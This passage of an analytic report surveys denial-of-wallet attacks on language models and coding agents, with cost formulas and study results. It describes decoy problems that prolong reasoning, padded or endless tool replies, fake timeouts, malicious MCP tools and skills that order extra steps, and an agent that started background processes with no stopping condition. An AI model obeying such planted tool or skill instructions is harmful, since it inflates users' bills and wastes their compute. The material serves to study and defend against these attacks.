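The token factor is an average over all questions, and a document that the search program missed counts as 1. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 13.12 times, a success rate above 90% and intact answers, but no single test achieved all three. The 13.12-fold increase was measured on GPT-5, where the search program retrieved 85% of the documents and only 21% were both retrieved and inconspicuous. The open-ended strategy is arguably the more serious threat to GPT-5, because it raised token consumption 7.6 times and left far fewer signs of an attack.

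GPT-5 is also the exception, since most other ratios are between 1 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that contradictions make a model that normally answers briefly reason at length. They report ratios without token counts, so the added cost in dollars is uncertain. If an answer without the attack took 600 tokens, close to what GPT-5 uses for reasoning on FreshQA, a factor of 13.1 would add about $0.15 at Opus 5.5's output price.

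CREEP also requires the attacker to guess what people will ask, because it writes each document for a target question. But the trained agents also work on collections they weren't trained on. One trained on Natural Questions raised consumption 2.65 times on HotpotQA, more than the same kind of agent did when trained on HotpotQA.

Contradictions can make a model call cost more even when the attacker has a different aim. Liu and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG, an older attack that plants false information to get wrong answers, and it raised consumption by a factor of 1.66 on Natural Questions. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictions in a document collection to prolong reasoning. Missing information can have a similar effect. Research reviewed in *Inducing Overthink* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to reason in circles when they lack a necessary premise, instead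 of declining to answer. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in a document that is merely inconsistent or incomplete.

### One call with numbers

Suppose a user asks about a web page of 5,000 tokens. The request also contains 20,000 tokens of cached instructions and tool descriptions, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The table shows what the call would cost on Opus 5.5 if someone tampered with the page in different ways. The decoy row uses o1's result on FreshQA, where about 330 tokens of planted text caused the model to generate about 6,600 extra reasoning tokens.

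| Change to the page | Uncached input | Cached input | Output and reasoning | Cost | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.044 | 1 |
| 2,000 invisible characters, four tokens each | 13,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.076 | 1.7 |
| A decoy problem | 5,330 | 20,000 | 7,600 | $0.177 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 tokens of ordinary text | 105,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.444 | 10.1 |

Bulk text adds the most to the victim's bill, but it requires 300 times as much planted text as the decoy. The decoy's text costs about a tenth of a cent to read, and the reasoning it triggers costs $0.13. An attacker would need about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text to add the same amount to the bill. The decoy's shorter length is an advantage where a long passage would stand out, such as in a code comment.

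### The most one call can cost

Just as the context window limits the input, the output cap limits what the model writes, including its reasoning. One call therefore can't cost more than:

(context window × input price) + (output cap × output price)

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) capped output at 16,384 tokens in their tests for *Beyond Max Tokens*. With that cap and a million-token window, a call to Opus 5.5 could cost at most $4.33, or $5.33 if the harness wrote all the input to the cache. Output accounts for only $0.33 of either total. A cap of 128,000 tokens would raise the output part to $2.56.

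The maximum cost of a call is higher with more expensive models. Kumar and colleagues quote $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 16,384 tokens cost $4.42 and the decoy's extra reasoning costs about $1.78. They also point out that a user whose call reaches a limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. The user would notice that, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the reasoning well below the limit.

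Zhou and colleagues use the same cap to compare attacks. If the cap is M tokens, Engorgio and OverThink can make a model output at most M tokens in one call, while an attack that keeps an agent running for n calls can produce up to n × M tokens.

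## Why does the cost multiply when an agent works in many steps?

Each model call normally includes the earlier conversation, so the user pays for an early tool output again on every later call. An attacker who controls a tool's output can use this to make a modest amount of text expensive.

### How the input adds up

Suppose the first call has P input tokens, containing the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's question. After each call, a tool returns T tokens and the harness adds them to the conversation. The second call then has P + T input tokens, the third has P + 2T, and the Nth has P + (N − 1)T.

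Over N calls, the model processes the starting prompt N times. It processes no returns on the first call, one on the second, two on the third and N − 1 on the last, which adds up to N(N − 1)/2 returns. This gives the formula that Zhang and colleagues use in *Persistent Billable State*:

total input = NP + N(N − 1)T/2

With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and returns of 2,000 tokens each, 20 calls process 480,000 input tokens. The starting prompt accounts for 100,000 of these, and the other 380,000 come from processing earlier returns again with each new call. Doubling the run to 40 calls raises the total to 1,760,000, or 3.7 times as much. In longer runs, earlier returns make up nearly all of the input, and doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it.

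Text adds more tokens to the total when it arrives early, because every later call includes it. If the first return in the 20-call run is 10,000 tokens longer, the total rises by 190,000 tokens, since 19 calls follow it. The same addition to the 19th return would raise the total by only 10,000.

Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, so the harness doesn't have to upload it each time. The model still has to process the stored text, and the provider still charges for it.

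The growth stops when the conversation fills the context window. The run in this example would fill a million-token window after about 498 calls. It would have processed 250 million input tokens by then, which cost $1,000 at Opus 5.5's ordinary rate.

### What caching changes

Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, but it lowers the price of most of them. The table shows what the same example costs at Opus 5.5's rates, assuming the harness writes each token to the cache once and reads it back on every later call. The costs exclude the model's output.

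| Calls | Total input | Cost without caching | Written to cache | Read from cache | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480,000 | $1.92 | 43,000 | 437,000 | $0.30 |
| 40 | 1,760,000 | $7.04 | 83,000 | 1,677,000 | $0.75 |
| 498 | 250 million | $1,000 | 1 million | 249 million | $55 |

With caching, going from 20 to 40 calls multiplies the cost by 2.5 instead of 3.7. The cost of writing to the cache grows in proportion to the number of calls, and only the cost of reading from it grows with the square of that number. Writing a token costs 25 times as much as reading it, so the total cost of reads doesn't exceed that of writes in this example until about the 50th call. After that, the quadratic growth returns, and in the longest run reads account for $50 of the $55 total.

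Caching saves less in practice than the table shows. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. The table's figures of 84% for 20 calls and 89% for 40 are higher partly because they exclude the cost of output, which caching doesn't reduce.

An attacker could also try to defeat the cache by making a malicious tool answer slowly. The cheapest cache lasts five minutes, so if the tool waits longer than that before each reply, the harness has to write the whole conversation to the cache again. The 20-call run would then cost $2.40, more than it costs with no caching at all. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price. This attack is inferred from the price list and wasn't tested in the studies discussed here. A harness could prevent it by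 timing out tool calls after a minute or two.

### Three ways to raise the total

Zhang and colleagues identify three quantities an attacker can increase: the length of the tool returns, the amount the model writes, and the number of calls. The next table shows the 20-call example with one of these changed at a time.

| Change | Calls | Total input | Extra output | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
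|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 480,000 | 0 | $1.92 | $0.30 |
| Returns are twice as long | 20 | 860,000 | 0 | $3.44 | $0.56 |
| Twice as many calls | 40 | 1,760,000 | 0 | $7.04 | $0.75 |
| Model writes 2,000 more tokens per call | 20 | 860,000 | 40,000 | $4.24 | $1.36 |

Extra calls add the most cost when there is no caching, but with caching extra output does, because the user pays the output price for it and then pays for it again as part of the history. The second charge applies only if the harness keeps what the model wrote, which it may not do for hidden reasoning. An attacker can also combine the three, and the most expensive attacks below make the agent take more steps and write more at each one.

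### Longer returns

A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the formula with a fairly recent model, GPT-5.5. The model had to find a fact in a three-page document by calling a search tool. When the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its first reply only, each of the three later calls was about 400 tokens larger than in a harmless run. When it padded every reply, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The model completed the task in all eight sessions. The researchers excluded the token counts from two sessions, which had unexplained jumps.

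Chen and colleagues tried much larger returns on Qwen3.8-Flash. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms, and ran the same tasks with and without an attack. These are the results for an agent without their defence:

| What the tools returned | Tokens per task | Relative to no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 179,400 | 1 |
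| Up to four results with 128 KiB of padding each | 274,700 | 1.5 |
| One result with 64 KiB of repetitive text | 285,500 | 1.6 |
| One result with 512 KiB of repetitive text | 912,800 | 5.1 |

The number of bytes added is a poor predictor of token use, since one 64 KiB addition used slightly more tokens than up to four 128 KiB additions. The attacks also visibly reduced the agent's task completion rate, from 76% under normal conditions to 57% at the highest level of repeated padding.

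### More calls

To make an agent take more steps, an attacker has to give it a reason to continue. The simplest is a false error. If a tool call returns a timeout error, the agent will probably try again, and each retry sends the whole conversation to the model. When Chen and colleagues injected four false timeouts per task, token consumption rose 22%, from 179,400 to 218,300. But the agent completed only 43% of the tasks, so a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

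Endless pages of search results are less conspicuous. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a report on a data breach, and the agent queries a document service. The service returns some partial matches and a note that more are on page two. Every reply is plausible, and it is sensible for the agent to request the next page.

An attacker who controls several tools can make them refer to one another. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 such tools in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* and offered them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Some divide a task into stages such as analysis, validation and refinement. Each stage includes an instruction to call the next, and the last sends the agent back to the first on the grounds that the work needs several rounds. Others include instructions to repeat the same check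 a growing number of times, or add side tasks that the user never requested.

They added these tools to the 44 ordinary ones in Qwen Code, a coding agent, and gave the agent seven programming problems that every model could solve without the added tools.

| Model | Tokens without the malicious tools | Tokens with them | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 |
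| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 |

MiniMax-M2 has the highest factor, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. If nearly all of GLM-4.6's 33.8 million tokens were input, they would cost about $135 on Opus 5.5 without caching, or about $7 if nearly all came from the cache.

The set-up favoured the attacker, because nearly a quarter of the tools were malicious and a session could run for up to 1,000 turns. Some runs ended only when they used up their budget, and they produced no answer. In a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, the largest increase was 14.6-fold. With that agent, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy on difficult science questions, but three models scored below 10% on a coding test.

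Lee and colleagues also tried a technique that shortens a model's reasoning, but GLM-4.7 still used 13 times its normal number of tokens on the coding test. Shorter reasoning reduces the tokens used in each step but does nothing to end the agent's loop.

Agents can also get into loops without malicious tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes deployed agents that had access to email, files and the chat service Discord. They had long, wasteful conversations and, in response to harmless requests, started background processes with no condition for stopping. The paper cites earlier research in which prompt injection caused endless action loops more than 80% of the time.

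### What 243 runs cost

Zhang and colleagues report the largest set of measurements of padded and endless replies. Their main data cover 243 runs on six model families: Qwen-3-235B, Nemotron-120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made calling the tool optional and counted a run even if the model stopped immediately.

The researchers tested six types of attack. Only some of the models had a listed price, so the costs below come from 78 runs in a slightly larger set of 256. The researchers calculated these costs from the listed input and output prices, without a discount for caching.

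| Attack | What the tool's replies do | Runs with a price | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add padding and ask for another call | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 |
| Polymorphic | Do the same, but vary the format and length | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 |
| Cross-tool | Send the agent to another tool on the same service | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 |
| Stealth | Start short and become longer later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 |
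| Output | Ask the model for long analyses and summaries | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 |
| Scheduled | Report low confidence, ask for the next page and grow steadily | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 |
| No attack | Answer a different, harmless task | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The cross-tool attack also changed the tools' descriptions, which gave the attacker more control than the other attacks did. Its costs and those of the output attack are rough estimates, because only three runs of each were priced.

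Total input tended to grow more when the model kept going for more turns. Across combinations of model and attack, the average number of turns had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of total input to the first call's input. All nine direct attacks on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two turns, and total input averaged only 23 times that of the first call. The stealth attack, which begins with small replies, averaged 386 times the first call's input on the same model. Results varied widely between repeated runs. In most polymorphic runs on Llama, the model made a single call and stopped, but in one it continued until it had processed more than 2,400 times its first input.

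### Why a ratio of 14,293 can cost so little

The highest ratio in the 243 runs was 14,293, on Mistral-Large. In the notation used above, this ratio of total input to first-call input is:

N + N(N − 1)T/(2P)

The ratio rises as the starting prompt gets shorter, because P is in the denominator. The 20-call example involves no attack, but it processes 480,000 tokens and has a ratio of 96. If the starting prompt is 100 tokens instead of 5,000, total input falls to 382,000 tokens and the cost without caching falls from $1.92 to $1.53, but the ratio rises about 40-fold, to 3,820.

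Ratios this large are much harder to reach with a coding agent like Claude Code, because it starts with many thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The ratios also aren't multiples of a normal bill, since even the harmless task had median ratios well above 1. On GPT-4o, the median ratio was 5,778 for the direct attack and 36 for the harmless task. The medians were 107 and 35 on GPT-4o-mini, and 40 and 42 on Llama-3.3-70B.

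The harmless runs used a different task from the attacks, so some of the difference in these comparisons could come from the task itself. The same problem affects the comparison between $3.404 and the most expensive harmless run, which cost $0.025.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test in which the harmless and attacked runs had the same four-turn structure, with five runs in each condition. This time they took caching discounts into account. The attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless version:

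| Attack | Model on Groq | Model on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.249 | 1.308 |
| Stealth | 0.880 | 1.004 |
| Scheduled | 1.192 | 1.235 |

In this test, which fixed the number of turns at four, padding alone added at most 31%. The stealth attack added almost nothing, probably because a four-turn run ends before its replies have grown much. Most of the loss in the longer runs must therefore have come from keeping the agent working, and a harness that stops early would avoid that loss. The test doesn't measure how expensive an unrestricted attack would be, because fixing the number of turns removes the attacker's main advantage.

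The results may also not hold for current models, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. A current model might recognise sooner that a search is unproductive, or it might follow the pages for longer. The GPT-5.5 experiment doesn't settle this, because its document had only three pages and the padding contained no instruction to continue.

### Making the agent write more at every step

Padding is cheap for an agent to read, particularly from a cache. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues designed an attack that makes the agent write the extra text itself on several calls in a row, so the text is billed at the higher output price.

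The attacker controls an MCP server, the program that offers a tool to the agent. The tool keeps its name, but its description now requires two additional inputs. One is a segment number, which makes the calls look like steps in a single procedure. The other is a long list that the agent must write out in full. If the list is complete, the server reports progress and requests the next segment. If the agent shortens the list, the server tells it to correct the format and try again. After the last segment, the server returns the correct result.

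The wording has to persuade a model to go through with this, and the researchers used a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search to find wording that worked. The algorithm starts from a version of the server's text that has already done well. A language model makes one small edit, and the algorithm tries the new version on a few requests. To decide which version to develop next, it calculates a score for each:

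score = average result + C × √(ln(1 + visits to the parent version) / (1 + visits to this version))

The first term favours versions that have worked, the second favours those the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the balance between them. The algorithm first makes edits to get the model to call the tool repeatedly and in the right order. Once that works reliably, it makes edits to lengthen the list, and it can also edit the correction messages if a model starts leaving parts out. Successful versions become starting points for other tools and models.

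Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 464 requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed one tool. These are three of the twelve combinations:

| Model and benchmark | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Factor | Cost of the output at Opus 5.5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $1.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | $1.64 |
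| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | $1.70 |

The figure of 658 compares output tokens on the same requests with a malicious server and with an honest one. The honest server's run is a fairer baseline than the first call of a session, but the factor is still higher for models that normally write little. Seed-32B has the lowest factor of the twelve models, yet an attack on it would cost the victim more money than one on Mistral-Large.

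The figures exclude input tokens, which also grow because the harness resends each list. If Mistral-Large wrote its 57,255 tokens in six roughly equal calls, resending them would add about $0.31 at Opus 5.5's cached rates.

The agents usually completed the task. With Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, 96.2% of requests produced both the long chain of calls and a correct answer, compared with 98.1% that produced a correct answer with the benign server. The gap was largest for a DeepSeek version of Llama, where the two figures were 76.3% and 95.4%.

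The search mattered more for the reliability of the effect than for its size. On Qwen-3-32B, a handwritten template already produced 37,425 output tokens on ToolBench, compared with 638 normally, and 51.3% of requests resulted in both the long chain and a correct answer. After the search, output rose to 65,273 tokens and that share rose to 80.5%.

When people run models on their own hardware, such an attack uses up their electricity and capacity. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The attack also raised use of the graphics-card memory reserved for ongoing conversations from below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines.

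These experiments all ran in a simulator based on the Qwen-Agent framework, with prepared tool results and no long tasks involving several tools. A coding agent with dozens of tools might abandon a tool that required very long lists, or the user might notice the lists and stop the agent. The attacker also needs more control than in the padding attacks, because the method depends on changing the description of the tool's inputs as well as the tool's replies.

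### Filling memory and disks

Keeping data from earlier steps can exhaust resources other than tokens. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues examined 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, looks for places where an agent stores data without a size limit, then writes and refines requests that make the agent store as much as possible. The tool found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the agents.

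One agent downloaded files for its users and never deleted them. It limited the length of each download and the number of turns in a session, but an attacker could fill the disk by starting new sessions. Another agent kept the whole conversation in memory but by default sent none of it back to the model. The growing history added no input tokens to later calls, but it could eventually make the program stop working.

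The attacker in this study is a user who sends requests directly to the agent. The study measures memory and disk space and gives no amplification factor for tokens. Its 36 vulnerabilities don't show that an outsider could increase anyone's model bill through a document or tool output.

### Putting the ratios side by side

The studies count different kinds of tokens and divide by different baselines. The table's last column converts the extra tokens to dollars at Opus 5.5's rates where possible. For studies that combine input and output tokens in one count, the column treats them all as input and gives a range, from the cost if every token is read from the cache to the cost with no caching.

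| Study | Highest ratio | What it counts | What it divides by | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | 14,293 | Input over a session | Input of the session's first call | At most $3.404 in any priced run, at the tested models' own prices |
| Zhang and colleagues, four-turn test | 1.31 | Cost, including caching discounts | A harmless run with the same structure | Less than a cent |
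| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output | The same requests with an honest server | $1.14, or about $1.46 with resent output |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Input and output | The same problems without the malicious tools | $1.29 to $26 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.1 | Input and output | The same tasks with ordinary tool results | $0.15 to $2.93 |

The ranking by ratio differs from the ranking by cost. GLM-4.6's 101-fold increase in the cyclic-tool study would cost at least $6.70, several times as much as the 658-fold increase on Mistral-Large. The conversion is approximate, because Opus 5.5 would divide the text into tokens differently and might respond differently to the attacks.

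A direct comparison would require running all the attacks on the same model, harness and tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt one with the cyclic tools or the list-writing attack because the original code for both was unavailable and the settings were too different.

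## What can skills and instruction files do to a coding agent's bill?

Most of the attacks on multi-step agents described so far need a tool that the attacker controls. An attack through a skill or an instruction file can need only text, because the agent reads that text as guidance on how to work. The attacker writes a procedure with many unnecessary steps, and the agent follows it.

### How an agent loads them

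An instruction file usually contains things like build commands and naming conventions. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer starts Claude Code in a folder, it loads the CLAUDE.md file from that folder and from every folder above it. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder once the model opens another file there. If it finds no CLAUDE.md, by default it reads AGENTS.md, which other coding agents also use. OpenAI's agent Codex reads AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the working folder. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the file nearest the working folder overrides the others because it comes last.

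Claude Code delivers the instruction file as a user message right after the system prompt, so the text reaches the model in the same form as the developer's own requests. Instructions are expected in such a file but out of place in a README, which reaches the model as a tool result. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow the instruction file strictly.

The instruction file applies for the whole session. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and adds it back to the context. It also loads the file at the start of the next session.

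An attacker could raise the bill by making an instruction file long. Claude Code accepts up to 4 MiB at launch, about a million tokens of English, while Codex stops at 32 KiB by default, or about 8,000 tokens. But Claude Code warns the developer about long files, and Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that caching makes them cheap. On Opus 5.5, a 10,000-token file adds about $0.09 to a session of 20 requests. An attacker can add more to the bill by telling the agent to do extra work.

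A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file, which normally starts with a short description. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* says that Claude Code normally shows the model only the descriptions at first. When the developer or the model invokes a skill, Claude Code loads its full text into the conversation, where it stays. After compaction, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total.

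A skill can also raise the bill without the model following any instructions, because settings at the top of the file can switch Claude Code to another model or a higher effort level for the rest of the turn. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5 would make each output token 2.5 times as expensive. This attack is an inference from the documentation, and the studies below didn't test it. A company can prevent the model switch by restricting which models its developers may use.

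### Files that come with a repository and skills that users install

Claude Code also loads skills stored in a repository, so a developer can receive one without choosing it.

| | Instruction file in a repository | Skill in a repository | Skill the user installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the user gets it | By cloning the repository | By cloning the repository | By choosing it, often from a public registry |
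| What the model sees first | The whole file | The description | The description |
| Where it applies | That repository | That repository | Often all of the user's projects |
| What the attacker has to do | Get a change into the repository | Get a change into the repository | Publish a skill that people want |

Some automated reviewers may load an instruction file from a pull request that nobody has merged, which would make the attacker's job easier.

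Repository skills have privileges that would help an attacker. If a repository contains a skill named "verify", Claude Code tells the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. A repository skill can also approve its own use of tools, even in a folder the developer has never marked as trusted, so the developer doesn't see the permission requests that might have revealed the extra work.

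The measurements below mostly concern installed skills. They are easier to judge if you know how much a task's cost varies without an attack.

### How much the same task varies

The twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found between the cheapest and most expensive of four runs isn't unusual. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which reports ten runs of each task, the most expensive run of a task typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest.

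*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a more general measure, a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the least expensive, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. Both predictions are close to the measured values, although the studies used different tasks.

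The bell curve understates the extremes, such as the 30-fold differences Bai's group saw on the same task. *TokenCast* (2026) also shows wide variation for GPT-5.4 on 48 tasks from four benchmarks.

### SkillBloat: rewriting a skill until it is expensive

In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen assume that the attacker controls a skill's text and any scripts that come with it, and that the user installs and invokes the skill. The attacker wants the agent to finish the task while using as many tokens as possible.

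The researchers took 50 real skills for work such as software engineering and biomedical analysis, with one task for each. In the screening phase, GPT-5.5 rewrote each skill in 15 ways. Some versions asked for long reports or a debate between five points of view. Others added rounds of quality checks, or a script that reported false errors so the agent would try again. The researchers ran each version once and kept the one that used the most tokens.

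In the optimisation phase, GPT-5.5 rewrote the winner five more times, using a record of what the agent had done. If the agent had ignored the extra steps, GPT-5.5 made the instructions more forceful. If the task had failed, it reduced the extra work they required. The table compares the most expensive run for each task with the average of three runs using the original skill.

| Agent and model | Average increase | Median increase | Largest increase | Tasks completed, original skill | Tasks completed, under attack |
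|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31× | 4.89× | 71.59× | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42× | 4.02× | 21.49× | 90% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15× | 6.10× | 75.86× | 86% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01× | 4.36× | 26.39× | 94% | 88% |

A GLM-5 model judged whether the agent had completed each task. Under attack, completion fell only for the GPT-5.5 configuration, which had done best without an attack. Neither Claude Code configuration used a Claude model, so the results may not apply to most Claude Code users.

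The rise from $0.21 to $5.41 happened in Codex with GPT-5.5, while the agent was sorting the experiences in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, the agent ran three commands and used 38,410 tokens. With the optimised one, it ran 28 commands, made ten file edits and used about a million tokens. It wrote an unrequested report and kept revising it in response to the false errors.

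The $5.41 estimate assumes that all input is billed at full price. If the agent had read nine-tenths of the input from a cache at a tenth of the price, the run would have cost about $1.36. Across all 50 tasks, the estimated cost with GPT-5.5 rose from $133 to $464, an increase of about $6.60 per task. The total rose 3.5-fold, less than the average per-task ratio of 6.01, because that average weights cheap and expensive tasks equally.

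Choosing the most expensive of 20 attack runs also inflates the results. With the normal variation described above, the most expensive of 20 runs would cost about 1.7 times as much as a typical run even if the rewritten skills had no effect. More attempts explain much of the gain from the optimisation phase. Averaged over the four configurations, the increase was 5.8-fold after screening and 7.7-fold after optimisation, but it was already 7.2-fold with five rewrites made without feedback.

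A follow-up test suggests that most of the effect is real. Zheng and Chen ran ten of the finished skills on new inputs for the same kind of task, using Claude Code with GLM-5. On average, the skills kept 92% of their original amplification.

### Clawdrain: a false verification procedure

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill in a working installation of OpenClaw with three commercial models. According to the skill, a data provider requires verification before releasing the answer. At each stage of verification, the agent must send a complete list of numbers to a script. The script responds with a request for the next stage, or for a correction if the list is incomplete, and finally returns the real data.

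The first version of the paper reported a six- to sevenfold increase in tokens. The latest version instead reports a 2.74- to 16.40-fold increase in input tokens. The table shows the median cost per request, with the increase in input tokens in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary request | 50 numbers, 2 stages | 1,000 numbers, 3 stages | 2,000 numbers, 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 (4.3×) | $0.120 (6.9×) | $0.286 (16.4×) |
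| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.022 (2.8×) | $0.021 (2.7×) | $0.023 (2.9×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.800 (4.2×) | $0.743 (3.8×) | $1.011 (5.1×), no correct result |

The lists themselves cost little, and most of the extra cost came from resending the conversation at each stage. In a simulator, the list-writing attack on MCP tools made models write tens of thousands of tokens, but OpenClaw gives the model a command line. DeepSeek soon wrote a short program to produce the numbers, so longer lists hardly affected its costs. Gemini wrote some of the numbers itself before it also used a program. Dong, Lu and colleagues tried to stop the agent from reusing a list by changing one number at each stage, but DeepSeek updated its program to include the new number.

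In the most expensive case, which used the longest lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, OpenClaw compacted the conversation, and the user paid for a run that didn't return the expected result. The $1.01 cost is an upper bound because it ignores caching discounts. About 95% of the input was cached. If that part were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the run would have cost about $0.21, compared with $0.05 for an ordinary request.

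What the user sees depends on the interface. A chat window can show each tool call along with the lists. A terminal that only summarises progress may show "Thinking", because the skill includes an instruction to display such messages. A scheduled run may show nothing until someone checks the logs. In one pair of Gemini runs, the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds. The failed Claude run also displayed a recovery warning. Dong, Lu and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed any of this.

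### A smaller detour

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, used a skill that contains text but no script. Its description presents it as a coordinator for a certain kind of work, so the agent selects it alongside the skills the task needs. Its full text contains instructions to first run a limited number of checks with other, harmless skills and then return to the original task.

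The test covered 491 tasks in OpenClaw and six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. On single tasks, the agents selected the skill 78% to 97% of the time. When they selected it and completed the task, token use rose by 50% to 81%. Completion rates stayed within 1.5 percentage points of normal. On 30 tasks written by outside users, the agent selected the skill only ten times, and token use in those runs rose by 45%.

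The instructions account for only part of the increase. On a sample of 89 tasks, the full attack raised token use by 58%. A version with the same description but almost no instructions still raised it by 29%, because loading and considering an irrelevant skill also uses tokens.

### Would the user notice?

Suppose a developer knows what a task typically costs. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the chance that an honest run costs as much as an attacked one would be:

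| Attack | Increase | Chance for an honest run |
|---|---|---|
| Detour, smallest average for any model | 1.5× | 1 in 12 |
| Detour, largest average for any model | 1.8× | 1 in 46 |
| Clawdrain, smallest increase | 2.7× | 1 in 3,500 |
| SkillBloat, smallest average | 5.4× | Less than 1 in a million |

These odds are rough, and the last two are probably too low because extreme runs are more common than a bell curve predicts. Still, the detour is easy to mistake for normal variation, whereas a fivefold increase is not.

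Most developers run a task only once, though, so they have no typical cost to compare it with. Their own sense of a task's difficulty doesn't help much. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. Expensive runs with no attack also involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which is similar to the behaviour SkillBloat causes.

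A daily total would make a large attack easier to see. If a detour added 67% to the cost of all of a developer's work, the average Claude Code cost of $13 per active day would rise to about $22, which is still within the $30 that 90% of users don't exceed. SkillBloat's 3.5-fold increase would raise the average to about $45. But a malicious skill affects only the tasks for which the agent uses it, so the real totals would probably be lower.

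### Does this apply to a plain instruction file?

None of these studies measured how much a malicious CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md adds to the bill. An instruction file would avoid one obstacle that skills face, because the agent doesn't have to select it. But SkillBloat optimised each skill for a particular task, and an instruction file would have to work on whatever task the developer gave the agent.

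Studies of non-malicious instruction files show that they can change how much work an agent does. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions well, ran more tests and cost more. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) instead found lower costs, with average output falling by 20% and average input by 10%. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), one way of supplying the guidance reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. The effect probably depends on the instructions in the file, and an attacker could write instructions to run more tests.

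The closest tests of malicious repository text used READMEs and a skill, not instruction files. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), conflicting text in a README raised token use by up to 36.3 times in agents with a built-in safety check, because the model spent tokens deciding whether the task was risky. The OverThink decoy problem had little effect in Claude Code when placed in a README, but a larger one in a skill. This suggests that the agent gives a skill more weight than a README, though it doesn't show how an instruction file would compare.

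Loading a malicious file also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* reports tests of files meant to make agents write insecure code. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Agents may be more likely to obey a file that asks for more testing, since careful developers ask for the same thing.

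Suppose an instruction file makes the agent run the tests ten more times in a session that already contains 100,000 tokens, and each run returns 5,000 tokens of results. On Opus 5.5, this would add roughly $0.50, half for storing the new results in the cache and half for rereading the conversation. One developer would hardly notice that, but the file affects everyone who works in the repository. For 20 developers who each run five such sessions a day, the extra cost would be about $50 a day.

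## What does automated AI review of code changes cost in ordinary use?

Many software teams use an AI tool to review pull requests, so when one person submits code, another person or a company pays for a model to read it. An ordinary review costs between a few cents and about $25, depending mainly on the service.

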